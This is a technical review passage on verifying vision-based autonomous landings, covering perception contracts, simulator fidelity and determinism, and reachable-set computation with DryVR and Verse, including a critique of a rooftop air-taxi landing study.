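Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the shrinking boxes with a requirement that the aircraft converge to its planned path. They measure the aircraft's distance from the path with a Lyapunov function V, which must keep falling until V ≤ 6.48. V is half the squared position error plus a term for orientation, so this target corresponds to a position error of 3.6 m when the orientation is perfect. The check passed in part of the environment range, both for rendered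 images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow.

Convergence alone does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches the path in time, though. The published condition only requires V to fall by 0.001 per second. An aircraft that starts 10 m off the path has V = 50 and at that rate would take 12 hours to reach the target, while the approach lasts under four minutes. V probably falls much faster in practice, but a landing proof would have to include a rate that brings the aircraft to the path before the approach ends.

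### From images to landings

Suppose that a contract holds for 95% of images and that a landing uses 1,000 images, about as many as each simulated aircraft flight used. The proof applies to a landing only if all 1,000 estimates stay inside the contract. The per-image rate does not determine how often that happens, so the proof does not necessarily cover 95% of landings.

The lateral-offset example shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose the estimate is exact in 95% of images and off by 30 m, always to the same side, in the other 5%. One bad image then moves the aircraft by 3 m, and eleven in a row move it from the centreline past the edge of the runway. The table compares three ways of spreading the same 5% of bad images over many landings.

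| Bad images occur | Landings with every estimate inside the contract | Landings that miss the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | Practically none | Fewer than one in a billion |
| In runs of 20, at random times | About 7% | About 3% |
| Throughout some flights and never in others | 95% | 5% |

When an error bound holds for 95% of images, the share of landings that the proof covers depends on how the errors outside the bound are spread across flights. If these errors occur independently from image to image, almost every landing contains at least one, so the proof covers almost no landings. Practically all of the landings still end on the runway, because the controller corrects for each error before many more occur. If the errors last for a whole flight, the proof covers 95% of landings and the rest miss the runway.

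If a share q of images falls outside the contract and each landing has T images, the share of landings with at least one such image is between q and the smaller of Tq and 100%. For q = 5% and T = 1,000, the range is 5% to 100%.

Errors in a real landing are likely to persist, because the sun hardly moves in four minutes and consecutive images look very similar. Li and colleagues' model reflects this by keeping the environment fixed during each flight and always producing the same estimate from the same image. By contrast, the model in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) draws a new random environment at every time step, so glare that spoils one image may be gone in the next. A guarantee from that model would not apply to a landing in which the glare lasts.

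In the 30 successful aircraft flights, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were inside the contract. Li and colleagues don't report how the other 410 or so were distributed across flights. The proof covers only flights in which every estimate was inside the contract, so it covers 29 of them if the 410 all came from the one flight that left the reachable set, and none if every flight had at least one.

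Sampling whole flights avoids the problem. If 3,000 randomly chosen flights all stayed inside the contract, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 leaves it, however the errors are spread. Reaching the same conclusion from separate images would require a per-image failure rate below one in a million. Showing that would take about 3 million independent images without a failure, as many as the 3,000 flights contain.

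Engineers could also use those 3,000 flights to measure directly how often the simulated aircraft lands safely, without needing a contract. The contract's remaining advantage is that it separates the network from the rest of the loop. Engineers who retrain the network can test it against the existing contract without repeating the reachability calculation, and if it fails, they can see in which states and lighting it does so.

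## How simulators model terrain, weather, sensors and flight

Simulating a whole landing requires running the entire closed loop, from the aircraft's movement to the camera image and back. No single program did all of this well enough for Bansal and colleagues' air taxi study, so they combined several. CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine, produces the images. Gazebo, a robotics simulator, computes the flight of the MiniHawk, a small aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off and lands vertically. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot controls the motors, and the Robot Operating System (ROS) passes messages between the programs.

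CARLA does not include aircraft. Gazebo simulates flight and renders images, but Bansal and colleagues consider its images too coarse for testing perception. They may be good enough for a simpler landing target. *Monocular visual autonomous landing system for quadcopter drones* (2021) used Gazebo for both the physics and the images of a drone landing on a single platform.

### One step of the simulation

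*Software-In-Loop-Simulation Using VR/Game Environment* (Voulgaris, 2023) describes an earlier version of this arrangement in which Gazebo and the autopilot run 100 times a second, while the camera, the perception network and the planner run 10 times a second.

Gazebo advances the aircraft by a hundredth of a second, using the current motor commands, and sends out the new pose. CARLA moves its virtual camera to the latest pose and renders the city from there, and a sensor model turns the result into a camera image. The YOLOv8 network puts a box around the helipad, and the software converts the centre of the box into a point on the ground. The planner then searches a three-dimensional grid for a path to that point. ArduPilot adjusts the motors to follow the path, and Gazebo computes about ten more steps before the next image.

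The conversion from pixel to ground is the pinhole calculation in reverse. If the camera points straight down from h metres above the pad and has a focal length of F pixels, a pad that appears n pixels from the middle of the image is

n × h / F

metres to one side. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the default camera image is 800 pixels wide and covers 90°, which makes F = 400. Most of the MiniHawk's flights start about 46 m above the pad, where one pixel would cover 11.5 cm of ground.

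This calculation needs the pad's height, which Bansal and colleagues assume is known, and the aircraft's tilt. From 46 m up, a 1° error in the tilt moves the computed position of the pad by 80 cm. A simulation that supplies the exact tilt leaves out this error.

CARLA plays little part in simulating the flight. According to the *System Architecture* documentation for AirTaxiSim, a closely related simulator, the user's own software sends CARLA a pose and gets sensor data back. CARLA will draw the view from any pose, including one inside a building, so another program must check for collisions. Bansal and colleagues do this by comparing the reachable set with boxes around the buildings and trees.

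### What the user can set

Bansal and colleagues list the starting pose, the location of the landing pad, the weather, the wind, the vehicle's parameters and the sensors. CARLA divides the weather and the camera into many separate settings. Its source code has 14 weather settings, none for snow.

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| Flight | Starting pose, landing pad, vehicle parameters, wind |
| Sky | Height and direction of the sun, cloud, three settings for how the air scatters light |
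| Weather near the ground | Rain, puddles, wetness, dust, wind, and the density, distance and falloff of fog |
| Camera | Image size, field of view, time between images, lens distortion, exposure, focus, motion blur |

A simulator can have a setting for an effect without modelling the effect accurately. For example, CARLA sets fog by density, but airports report visibility in metres, so someone would have to work out which density corresponds to which visibility.

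### Terrain and surfaces

A game engine can fill a city with buildings, trees and moving traffic. In one example from the *AirTaxiSim* project, an air taxi descends slowly onto a street and the cars stop to avoid it, causing a traffic jam. *AirTaxiSim* (2025) presents the simulator as a way to test such dangerous or unusual situations and to generate datasets.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, the planner receives the exact positions of the obstacles, so the perception system doesn't have to find them. The results therefore don't show what happens when a perception system puts an obstacle in the wrong place or misses one, such as a crane.

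Small errors in how the terrain model places a runway matter because the pose calculation relies on surveyed positions. If the simulator draws the runway 3 m to the left of its surveyed position, even a perfect detector gives a pose that is 3 m off. Bougacha and colleagues had to correct offsets of this size between their image sources.

A runway's surface texture is harder to simulate accurately than its position. A simulated runway may lack the real one's tyre marks, repairs and worn paint, or repeat the same patch of asphalt along its length. Such details can matter, as they did when one of Katz and colleagues' image generators left out centreline dashes.

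### Light and weather

Light has the best-documented effect on landing networks. In Li and colleagues' simulated approaches, glare that depended on the sun's angle caused the keypoint network to fail. A simulator with a single brightness setting would not reproduce that glare.

*Recent Developments on Photo Realistic Simulation and VTOL Vehicle* (Yoon, 2025) reports simulated helipad landings with random starting positions and lighting. A landing counted as a success if the aircraft came within 4 m of the pad's centre horizontally and 1 m vertically. The aircraft succeeded from 5 of 10 starting positions, and from 7 of 10 after the researchers retrained the detector using rescaled images and images with altered brightness. With so few flights, the improvement could easily be chance. Since position and lighting both varied, the test doesn't show how many failures were due to the lighting.

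Fog reduces contrast with distance. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that remains at distance d is roughly

e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, taken here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 1,000 m, a helipad seen from 46 m keeps 87% of its contrast, whereas a runway threshold 1,000 m away keeps only 5%. A detector that copes with fog above a helipad could therefore fail in the same fog on a runway approach. The drone tests by Li and colleagues varied fog and light together, so they don't show how much of the trouble the fog caused.

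Other sensors can help when visibility is poor. A MathWorks article describes simulated approaches to a heliport in Portland, in clear air and in fog. The simulation produces inertial and satellite-navigation data along with the images, so engineers can test a system that combines all three. The satellite-navigation model needs to include realistic errors, since tall buildings block and reflect the signals.

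Rain and night are harder to reproduce than a change in brightness. Wet asphalt reflects lamps and sky, which can hide painted markings or create bright shapes that move with the camera. At night, a pilot sees a runway mainly by its lights, so the simulator has to model the lamps and the camera's response to them. Bansal and colleagues trained their detector on Google Earth photographs of helipads, some edited to look like night or heavy rain. The edits make the training images more varied, but an edited daytime photograph keeps its daytime shadows and lacks the reflections of a wet surface.

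### The camera

A real camera adjusts its exposure as the scene gets brighter or darker. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* describes settings that simulate this, with separate speeds for adapting to brighter and darker scenes. Simulating exposure makes the test more realistic but complicates the proof, because the image depends on what the camera saw a moment earlier. An aircraft that has just turned away from the sun gets a different image from one that has held the same pose for several seconds. The perception contracts described earlier use only the state and the environment, so either exposure would have to become part of the state or the contract would have to allow for every possible exposure.

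Motion blur depends on how fast the view changes. CARLA's source code calculates the exposure time from the brightness of the scene and divides it by the time between images to get the amount of blur. At night, when exposures are long, lamps become streaks. In the earlier runway example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an aircraft turning at 5° per second smears the runway edges by about 1.7 pixels during a 1/50 s exposure. An error of about that size in the runway's apparent width can shift the estimated distance by tens of metres.

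Lens distortion shifts points by different amounts across the image. A 1% inward shift at the left or right edge of the image from CARLA's default camera moves a helipad by 4 pixels, or 46 cm on the ground from a height of 46 m. Engineers can correct for distortion if they have measured the lens, but a simulation without distortion doesn't test the measurement or the correction.

Dirt and water droplets on the lens stay in the same part of the image while the scene moves. If dirt covers something the network needs, it may cause errors throughout a flight. In the previous section's examples, the errors that took the aircraft off the runway were long-lasting ones. The effect of dirt on landing networks is largely unmeasured. The closest evidence is the blank-patch test by Geng and colleagues, in which some areas of the image affected the controller more than others.

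### Delay

A real aircraft keeps moving while its vision system processes an image. At 70 m/s, a typical airliner's approach speed, it travels 7 m during a delay of a tenth of a second.

Simulators can easily leave out the time a network takes to run. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world waits for outside programs to finish before it moves on, so a slow network adds no simulated delay. Bansal and colleagues note that the MiniHawk's onboard computer has limited performance, so its delay could be longer than on the desktop machines often used for simulation.

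Leaving out a delay can change the verdict on a controller. Suppose a controller removes 110% of the measured lateral offset at each step and the estimate is exact. With no delay, an aircraft 20 m to the right moves to 2 m on the left after one step and 0.2 m on the right after two. If each image is one step old, the equation becomes

y(k+1) = y(k) − 1.1 y(k−1)

and the aircraft is 24 m to the left after two steps. It then swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 5% per step. The network is perfect in both cases.

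The opposite error is also possible. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that a game engine can draw a frame late when the computer is busy, which could affect tests of perception. The delay then depends on the test computer instead of the aircraft. Engineers can avoid both errors by running every program on one simulated clock and adding a fixed delay measured on the real hardware. *CARLA-Air* (2026) does the first by flying drones inside CARLA with a control loop tied to the simulator's clock. In its landing example, a drone starts about 12 m above a moving vehicle and lands on the roof with an error of less than half a metre.

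### Wind and the last few metres

CARLA receives the aircraft's pose from Gazebo, so CARLA's wind setting cannot push the aircraft, and any wind that affects the flight has to be part of the physics model. If a user changes only the CARLA setting, the trees may sway while the aircraft flies as if the air were still.

The simplest wind model uses one speed and direction everywhere. Some researchers compute how air flows around a set of buildings and then load the result into the flight simulator, so the aircraft meets different winds at different places. If that flow is steady, it contains no gusts. A controller can gradually correct for a steady wind, but a gust pushes the aircraft before the controller can respond.

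Measurements of gusts near buildings are still scarce. Aerospace America describes how researchers at NASA's Armstrong centre in California flew two drones and several weather balloons close to buildings over two months to fill gaps in the data that simulations need.

Ground effect is the change in lift close to a surface. A rotor just above the ground usually produces more lift for the same power, so the aircraft may float when it should settle. At the edge of a rooftop, only the rotors over the roof gain this lift, which tilts the aircraft. Bansal and colleagues do not mention ground effect, although every flight in their study ends on a rooftop pad.

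The small size of the simulated aircraft limits how well the flight results apply to passenger aircraft. The simulator originally had a NASA model of a passenger air taxi, but the landing study uses the MiniHawk, a small drone. A gust that throws a small drone off course may barely move a passenger aircraft, which is heavier and takes longer to stop or change direction. But the real MiniHawk runs the same ArduPilot software as the simulated one, so the control software doesn't need to be modeled.

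### Choosing where the images come from

Each source of images suits a different part of the problem.

| Source | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, such as X-Plane | Combines flight physics, airports and images in one program | Much of the scenery is generic |
| Satellite-imagery renderer, such as Google Earth | Shows the appearance of real airports and helipads | The photograph fixes the shadows and season, and there is no flight model |
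| Game engine, such as CARLA on Unreal | Gives control over sun, weather, traffic and camera | Someone has to build a 3D model of each real site |
| Robotics simulator, such as Gazebo | Models the aircraft's physics and connects easily to an autopilot | Coarse images |
| Gaussian splat scene | Recreates a real place from photographs, including its depth | The lighting is that of the original photographs |

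Satellite imagery is good for training because it includes the variety of real sites. It is less useful for testing changes in the sun's position, because the shadows in the photographs stay fixed when the software moves the sun. A game engine redraws the shadows, but testing whether an aircraft can land at a particular airport requires an accurate model of that airport.

Bansal and colleagues train the network on Google Earth images and test it in CARLA. The test images differ in style from the training images, which makes this a harder and more informative check than testing on more Google Earth images. The test still doesn't show how the network would respond to images from the MiniHawk's real camera.

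### Getting the same flight twice

A simulator is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always produce the same run. Game engines often aren't, because their designers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs vary in CARLA. They had cars and pedestrians follow fixed routes through a road junction, repeated each scene 1,000 times, and recorded every position. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the computer's processors to as much as 95%.

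The table gives the largest standard deviation of any car's or pedestrian's position at any moment. The last column excludes everything after a collision and all runs in which the processors were more than 75% loaded.

| Scene | All results | Before collisions, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
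| Car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Less than a billionth of a centimetre | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |

Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 cm, which all the scenes met under the restrictions in the last column. They recommend ending a test at the first collision. After a car hit a pedestrian, even an uninvolved second car began to follow different paths about five seconds later.

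They suspect that much of the variation comes from the order in which the computer runs its tasks. Giving the simulator higher priority reduced the variation under heavy load but didn't remove it. Unreal's options for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. Rounding errors, which people often blame, don't cause variation by themselves, because the same calculation in the same order produces the same error.

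A standard deviation can hide rare large differences. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. Three differences of 10 cm in 1,000 runs give a standard deviation of only 0.55 cm, well within the tolerance. Someone who did only ten runs would have a 97% chance of seeing none of the large differences.

Verification from sampled flights depends on the simulator being repeatable. Such methods use a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two flights can get, given the distance between their starting states. Suppose the bound is K times that distance. If two flights start 1 m apart and end 50 cm apart, K must be at least 0.5. If random variation in the simulator adds 5 cm to the final distance, the minimum K rises to 0.55. For flights that start 1 cm apart and would otherwise end 0.5 cm apart, the same 5 cm raises it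 from 0.5 to 5.5. If two flights start from the same state, the bound is zero whatever the value of K, so no K can account for the variation.

A verifier can allow for the variation by adding a fixed margin to the bound, but this requires a reliable limit on the variation. It can also treat each flight as a random sample and accept only a statistical guarantee. Where possible, it is simpler to remove the variation by fixing the time step and random seeds, keeping the load low and running all the programs on one clock. Chance and colleagues also advise using the same software version throughout, since a new version can change the results. Yoon reports that the air taxi group has moved to a new version of CARLA based on Unreal Engine 5, so its results could change.

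The measurements by Chance and colleagues included no camera images and no controller that reacts to them. In a landing, the controller's feedback could reduce small differences, but the planner could also magnify them. The MiniHawk's planner uses the A* algorithm, which finds a shortest path through the grid using only moves along the three axes. With no obstacles and all moves weighted equally, there are 160,160 equally short paths to a point 3 cells to the right, 3 forward and 10 down. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which one the aircraft takes. If that rule depends on anything that varies between runs, two flights from the same state can follow visibly different paths.

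Bansal and colleagues report that the MiniHawk simulated in Gazebo occasionally became unstable, probably because numerical errors built up in the physics calculation. They identified these flights by hand and removed them before computing the reachable sets, arguing that the real aircraft would not behave that way. They don't say how many flights they removed. Removing them is reasonable if the cause is purely numerical, but real aircraft can also lose control, especially while their rotors tilt between forward flight and hovering. A person looking at a failed flight may not be able to tell the two causes apart. Rerunning each removed flight with a smaller physics time step would be a fairer test, since an instability caused by numerical error should then disappear.

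## Computing reachable sets from simulated flights

Bansal and colleagues' simulator can show where an aircraft goes from one starting state, but it has no equations that a verification program could apply to a whole set of states. To cover the states between the simulated ones, the program needs a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two flights can get.

Bansal and colleagues used this approach to check five kinds of rooftop landing, with ten simulated flights for each. They concluded that the system lands safely in all five.

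### From a few flights to a tube

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) developed the method for cars and engines in *DRYVR*, and their tool is called DryVR. Bansal and colleagues ran the same algorithm in Verse, a newer tool that also computed the reachtubes for the landing system's perception contract.

Suppose that two flights, τ₁ and τ₂, start in states x₁ and x₂. A discrepancy function β must satisfy

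|τ₁(t) − τ₂(t)| ≤ β(x₁, x₂, t)

at every time t, for every pair of flights from the starting set. It must also shrink to zero as x₁ and x₂ come together. The inequality makes the tube wide enough to contain every flight, and the shrinking lets a verifier tighten the tube by simulating flights from closer starting states.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw starting states at random from the starting set and simulate a flight from each.
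2. Fit a discrepancy function to the distances between these flights.
3. Enlarge each flight at every time step by the value of β for the most distant starting state that the flight has to represent.
4. Take the union of the enlarged flights, which is the computed reachtube.
5. Check that the tube ends inside the landing region and misses every obstacle.

In the lateral-offset example with an exact estimate, the controller removes 10% of the offset at each step, so the distance between any two flights also shrinks by 10%. Flights that start 20 m and 10 m to the right are 7.0 m and 3.5 m to the right after ten steps. The function β = |x₁ − x₂| × 0.9ᵏ gives the distance between any two flights after k steps. One simulated flight along the centreline, enlarged by 20 × 0.9ᵏ metres, therefore covers every start up to 20 m to either side. After 20 steps this tube extends 2.4 m each way, which matches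 the exact reachable set. A program could compute the tube from the simulated flights alone, without the equation.

### Fitting the bound

The main form that Fan and colleagues fit is exponential:

β(x₁, x₂, t) = |x₁ − x₂| K e^(γt)

K is a constant and γ is a growth rate, which is negative if flights converge. Dividing by the starting distance and taking logarithms turns the requirement into

ln( |τ₁(t) − τ₂(t)| / |x₁ − x₂| ) ≤ γt + ln K

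Each pair of flights gives one point at each time on a graph of the logarithm of the distance ratio against time. The program needs a straight line with every point on or below it. Many lines qualify, so it picks the one with the lowest γT + ln K, where T is the length of the flight.

Even a small growth rate makes the tube useless over a long flight. With γ = 0.1 per second, the bound grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 100 s. DryVR can divide the flight into intervals and fit a separate growth rate to each. Chaining the intervals multiplies the bound by K once per interval, but the published formula for this method includes K only once, so it follows only if K is 1.

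Since the program has seen only some of the points, other points could lie above the line. Fan and colleagues limit this risk with a theorem that assumes the sampled points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the number of samples k satisfies

k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than a share ε of the distribution lies above the line. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 300 samples.

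The proof is as follows. If more than a share ε of the points lie above the line, each sample had a chance of less than 1 − ε of missing them, so the chance that all k samples missed them is less than (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most δ. But this argument assumes the line was fixed before sampling, and DryVR chooses its line only after seeing the samples. The sample size for the perception contract has the same flaw.

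The theorem can be repaired at a moderate cost. A standard result for linear programs fitted to random samples allows for the two fitted numbers, K and γ, and requires

(1 − ε)ᵏ + kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ δ

This raises the 300 samples to 473.

Fan and colleagues also prove that DryVR's "safe" verdicts are sound if every fitted function is a discrepancy function. The sampling theorem allows exceptions and cannot establish that condition with certainty, so the combined guarantee is statistical.

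Small samples worked well on the systems that Fan and colleagues tested. They fitted functions for dozens of driving and engine modes and checked each one against 1,000 new simulations. Functions fitted to more than 10 simulations held at 96% of the test points, and those fitted to more than 20 held at over 99.9%. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) recommends a few dozen simulations for typical automotive models. Those models had no camera in the loop. The percentages count individual time points, so they don't measure how many pairs of simulations exceed the bound at some point.

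### Splitting the starting set and following decisions

Like the algorithm that refines perception contracts, DryVR splits the starting set when the tube is too wide to determine whether the system is safe. It then simulates new flights from each part and fits new functions. In one test, a car overtook another that started 14 to 16 m down the road. DryVR proved the manoeuvre safe after four rounds of refinement, which took about three and a half minutes. When the other car started 4 to 6.5 m down the road, DryVR found a collision.

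DryVR treats the motion as a black box, but it needs an explicit description of the system's modes, such as cruising, braking and changing lane, and of when the system may switch between them. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made these descriptions easier to write. The user writes an agent's decision rules in Python, and Verse builds a tree of the possible decisions and computes a separate reachable set for each branch. In the paper's example, a drone that gets too close to another may climb or descend to a different track, so Verse computes one set for climbing and another for descending.

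Within a branch, the aircraft's starting state and mode must determine its motion. Bansal and colleagues supplied their whole landing simulation, including the detector, planner and autopilot, as the black box, so Verse couldn't create separate branches for the planner's choices.

### Five rooftop landings

The helipad is on top of a building, with its centre at (0, 0, 29) in metres. In the three scenarios without an intruder, the MiniHawk starts at a random point in a 10 m cube centred on (0, 0, 75). Each of the five reachable sets comes from ten flights, recorded every 0.25 s for 100 s.

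| Scenario | How the aircraft gets its landing target | Intruder | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideal: the exact centre of the pad | No | The set shrinks to a small region inside the landing area and misses all obstacles |
| 2 | Synthetic: a random point near the centre | No | The set converges towards the pad but ends wider than in scenario 1 |
| 3 | Synthetic, as in scenario 2 | Yes | The set misses the intruder but is wider, especially along the y axis |
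| 4 | YOLOv8 detector | No | The set misses all obstacles, with some uncertainty left in all three coordinates |
| 5 | YOLOv8 detector | Yes | The set misses the intruder and is narrower along the y axis than in scenario 3 |

Only scenarios 4 and 5 test the camera and detector. The synthetic target in scenarios 2 and 3 represents a positioning system with errors, such as GPS among tall buildings.

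Bansal and colleagues conclude that both landing conditions hold and that the system is "safe and reliable" under the conditions they describe. One of them goes further on a project page, *VTOL Landing Verification*, and calls the MiniHawk suitable for real-world autonomous use. In the study itself, the team calls for hardware and outdoor tests to find failures that simulation may miss.

The written results support the collision condition better than the landing condition. Bansal and colleagues say that the final set lies inside the landing area for scenario 1. For the other four scenarios, they describe only convergence towards the pad or the absence of collisions, and they give no dimensions for the landing area or the final sets.

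Scenario 4 also leaves some uncertainty about the aircraft's height after 100 s. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted landing point, but the system receives the pad's height in advance. The uncertainty may come from enlarging the simulated flights. But if some flights were still in the air at 100 s, the aircraft had not met the landing condition.

Bansal and colleagues note that their tube for scenario 1 contains all the simulated flights, and they offer this as evidence that the tube is large enough. But the method builds the tube by enlarging those same flights, so it would contain them however poor the fit was. A real test would use new flights, as Fan and colleagues did with their 1,000 extra simulations.

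### What ten flights support

The sampling theorem gives very different results depending on what counts as a sample. Ten flights form 45 pairs, and a 100 s flight has 400 time steps after the start, so the graph has 45 × 400 = 18,000 points. The table gives the largest share of failures consistent with each sample count, at 95% confidence.

| What counts as a sample | Number of samples | Published theorem | Corrected for the two fitted numbers |
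|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at every time step | 18,000 | 0.017% | 0.026% |
| Every pair | 45 | 6.7% | 10% |
| Pairs with no flight in common | 5 | 60% | 66% |

The theorem requires independent samples, which rules out the two larger counts, 18,000 points and 45 pairs. The distance between two flights barely changes in a quarter-second, so most of the points add little information. Each flight belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual flight would affect all nine.

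Ten flights can be split into only five pairs that share no flight. The corrected theorem then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the fitted bound fails for fewer than about two-thirds of pairs, which is far too weak to support a claim of safety.

That figure is a worst case, and the fitted functions may be much better than it suggests. In Fan and colleagues' tests, functions fitted to just over ten simulations held at most points. But the landing system's detector and grid planner can respond abruptly to small changes, so experience with smoother automotive models may not apply to it.

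Reducing the failure share to 1% would take 473 separate pairs, or 946 flights. If the simulator runs in real time, that is about 26 hours of flying per scenario. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that more flights would make the reachable sets more reliable but would take more computing time. About a day of simulation per scenario seems reasonable for a study of this size.

### A landing target drawn at random

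Fan and colleagues assume that the simulated trajectories are deterministic, but those in scenarios 2 and 3 are not. The aircraft's target there is a random point with a standard deviation of 1.5 m along the x and y axes, so two flights from the same start can head for different points.

As with random variation in the simulator, no discrepancy function can account for this difference. The program can still fit a function to ten flights, because random starts almost never coincide, but the result depends on chance. Two targets are 2.7 m apart on average, so flights that start 10 cm apart could easily end 2.7 m apart, a ratio of 27. The closest two of ten random starts in the 10 m cube are typically about 1.7 m apart, so ratios that large would rarely appear in the sample.

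The verifier can restore determinism by adding the target's x and y coordinates to the starting state. Two flights from the same position with targets 3 m apart then start and end 3 m apart in the enlarged state. The starting set has five dimensions instead of three, so ten flights cover it even more thinly. Bansal and colleagues describe the starting states only by position and do not mention adding the target.

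The normal distribution also has no outer limit. Bansal and colleagues chose the spread to keep the sampled targets on the helipad, but a small share of targets will fall outside a pad of any size. On a circular pad with a radius of 4 m, for example, about 2.9% of targets would miss the pad, but a sample of ten targets would have a 75% chance of including no misses. Proving that every flight lands on the pad would require a bounded range of targets. Without one, the proof would have to state a probability of missing.

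The camera scenarios fit the assumption better. If the scene and weather are fixed, the aircraft's pose determines the image, which determines the detector's output. Two flights from the same start should then follow the same path, apart from the variation between runs that Chance and colleagues measured. The requirement that β shrink to zero is still a problem, because a tiny change in the starting position can shift the detected box by a pixel or make the planner choose a different route.

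### Flights that pass on both sides of an intruder

The intruder in scenarios 3 and 5 is a larger aircraft that stays at (0, 0, 60), between the MiniHawk and the pad. It is 6.4 m long on the x axis, 10.8 m long on the y axis and 2.2 m high. If the MiniHawk started anywhere in the original cube, it would pass the intruder on different sides in different flights. Even if every flight were safe, Bansal and colleagues expected the computed set to cover the space between the flights, including the space occupied by the intruder.

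The false alarm arises because the discrepancy function applies a single bound to every pair of flights. Suppose two flights start 20 cm apart and pass the intruder on opposite sides along the x axis. They are then at least 6.4 m apart, 32 times their starting distance. The bound must allow that ratio for all pairs, so even flights that stay close together get a very wide tube. Simulating more flights from the same starting set cannot remove the false alarm, because some pairs really do separate this far.

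The usual remedy is to partition the starting set into smaller cells. In most cells, every flight passes the intruder on the same side, so a function fitted to that cell alone gives a narrow tube. Together, these tubes can leave a gap around the intruder. Cells that contain a point where the planner switches sides remain undecided, but making the cells smaller reduces the share of the starting set that is undecided.

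Each cell needs its own flights, but Bansal and colleagues had simulated their flights before the analysis. Halving the cube along each axis would produce eight cells with just over one flight each on average. Fitting a discrepancy function takes at least two, so they needed to run the simulator again for each cell.

Instead, they narrowed the starting range so that every flight would pass behind the intruder. In scenarios 3 and 5, x runs from −5.5 to −3 m, y from −1.5 to 1.5 m and z from 73 to 77 m. This range has a volume of 30 m³, 3% of the original cube.

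The narrower range also makes the manoeuvre easier. About 64% of the original cube lies directly above the intruder, compared with 8% of the new range. From the other 92%, the centre of the MiniHawk could descend vertically without entering the intruder, though its wings and rotors also need some clearance. The reachable sets therefore give little information about starts directly overhead, where the aircraft must first move several metres sideways. Bansal and colleagues disclose the narrowing and explain why they did it, but their claim that the system avoids the intruder applies only to starts within this small range.

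Scenario 5 is harder for the detector because the intruder hides the pad. From the middle of the starting range, the line to the pad's centre passes through the intruder. If the detector draws its box around only the visible part of the pad, the box is not centred on the pad. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless found a narrower set along the y axis than in scenario 3, and concluded that the detector's errors vary less than the synthetic ones. That may be true, but the spread of ten flights is a rough measure, and they do not report the detector's errors directly.

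### Conditions left out of the reachable sets

The planner receives the exact positions of the intruder and the other obstacles. From the narrowed starting range, a vertical descent would clear the intruder's side by at most 2.3 m, so an error of a few metres in the intruder's estimated position could cause a collision.

Bansal and colleagues removed the unstable flights by hand, which also affects the statistical guarantee. The sampling theorem applies only to the distribution the samples come from, and after the removals that distribution contains only flights a person judged to be stable. If they removed one flight in eleven, the guarantee would not cover about 9% of the simulator's flights. Those flights would probably also have produced the largest distances on the graph, and so a wider tube.

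None of the five scenario descriptions mentions varying the weather or wind. Bansal and colleagues show separate examples of the detector finding helipads in different light, but these examples aren't used to compute the reachable sets. The starting states vary only in position, with no stated range for speed, heading or tilt. A flight in a crosswind or with the sun low in the sky is therefore outside the verified conditions, unless the fixed settings included those conditions.

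The method could cover such conditions in the same way as the random target. It could treat a steady wind speed or the height of the sun as an extra coordinate of the starting state that stays constant during the flight. Each added coordinate enlarges the set of starting states that the simulated flights have to cover. Gusts are harder to include because they change throughout the flight, so the starting state would have to contain the whole sequence of gusts.

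### Jumps, branches and sensors in the 2026 version of Verse

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an abrupt controller loosens the fitted bound. The test system moves a point towards a target under a controller that acts 100 times a second. When the command varied smoothly with the measured position, the final set was 1.21 times as large as the starting set. When the command was rounded to steps of 0.05, the ratio rose to 3.46, because two nearby flights could receive different commands and the discrepancy function had to allow for the difference.

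A vision-based landing system has several sources of such jumps, including whole pixels, detected boxes and the planner's grid. Making every control decision an explicit branch does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues did this with the smooth controller, Verse rounded the set outwards to a box at each of 124 switches, so the final set grew to 105 times the size of the starting set. The calculation also took 16 times as long.

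Explicit branches are more promising for a few large decisions. If Verse's decision rules included the choice of which side to pass the intruder on, Verse could compute a separate tube for each side, even from starting cells where both choices are possible. The small control decisions could stay inside the simulated flight.

The same paper applies Verse to drones with neural network controllers that do not use camera images. For two drones in a pair of stacked corridors, Verse proved in under 6 seconds that they stay at least 1 m apart. For three drones, it found in 12 seconds that one could enter a forbidden region after descending to avoid another.

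For the two-drone case, Li and colleagues also replaced DryVR's exponential function with NeuReach, which trains a neural network to predict the size of the reachable set. The calculation then took 161 seconds, most likely because of the training. In a three-car test on an imported road map, Verse explored 7 combinations of modes with DryVR and 49 with NeuReach, because NeuReach's wider tube satisfied the conditions for more mode switches.

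Verse can represent a sensor with bounded noise, such as an error of up to half a metre in the positions of other vehicles, but this noise affects only the decision to switch modes. In a vision-based landing, an error in the pad's estimated position affects how the aircraft steers throughout the descent, so the simulated flights have to include that error.

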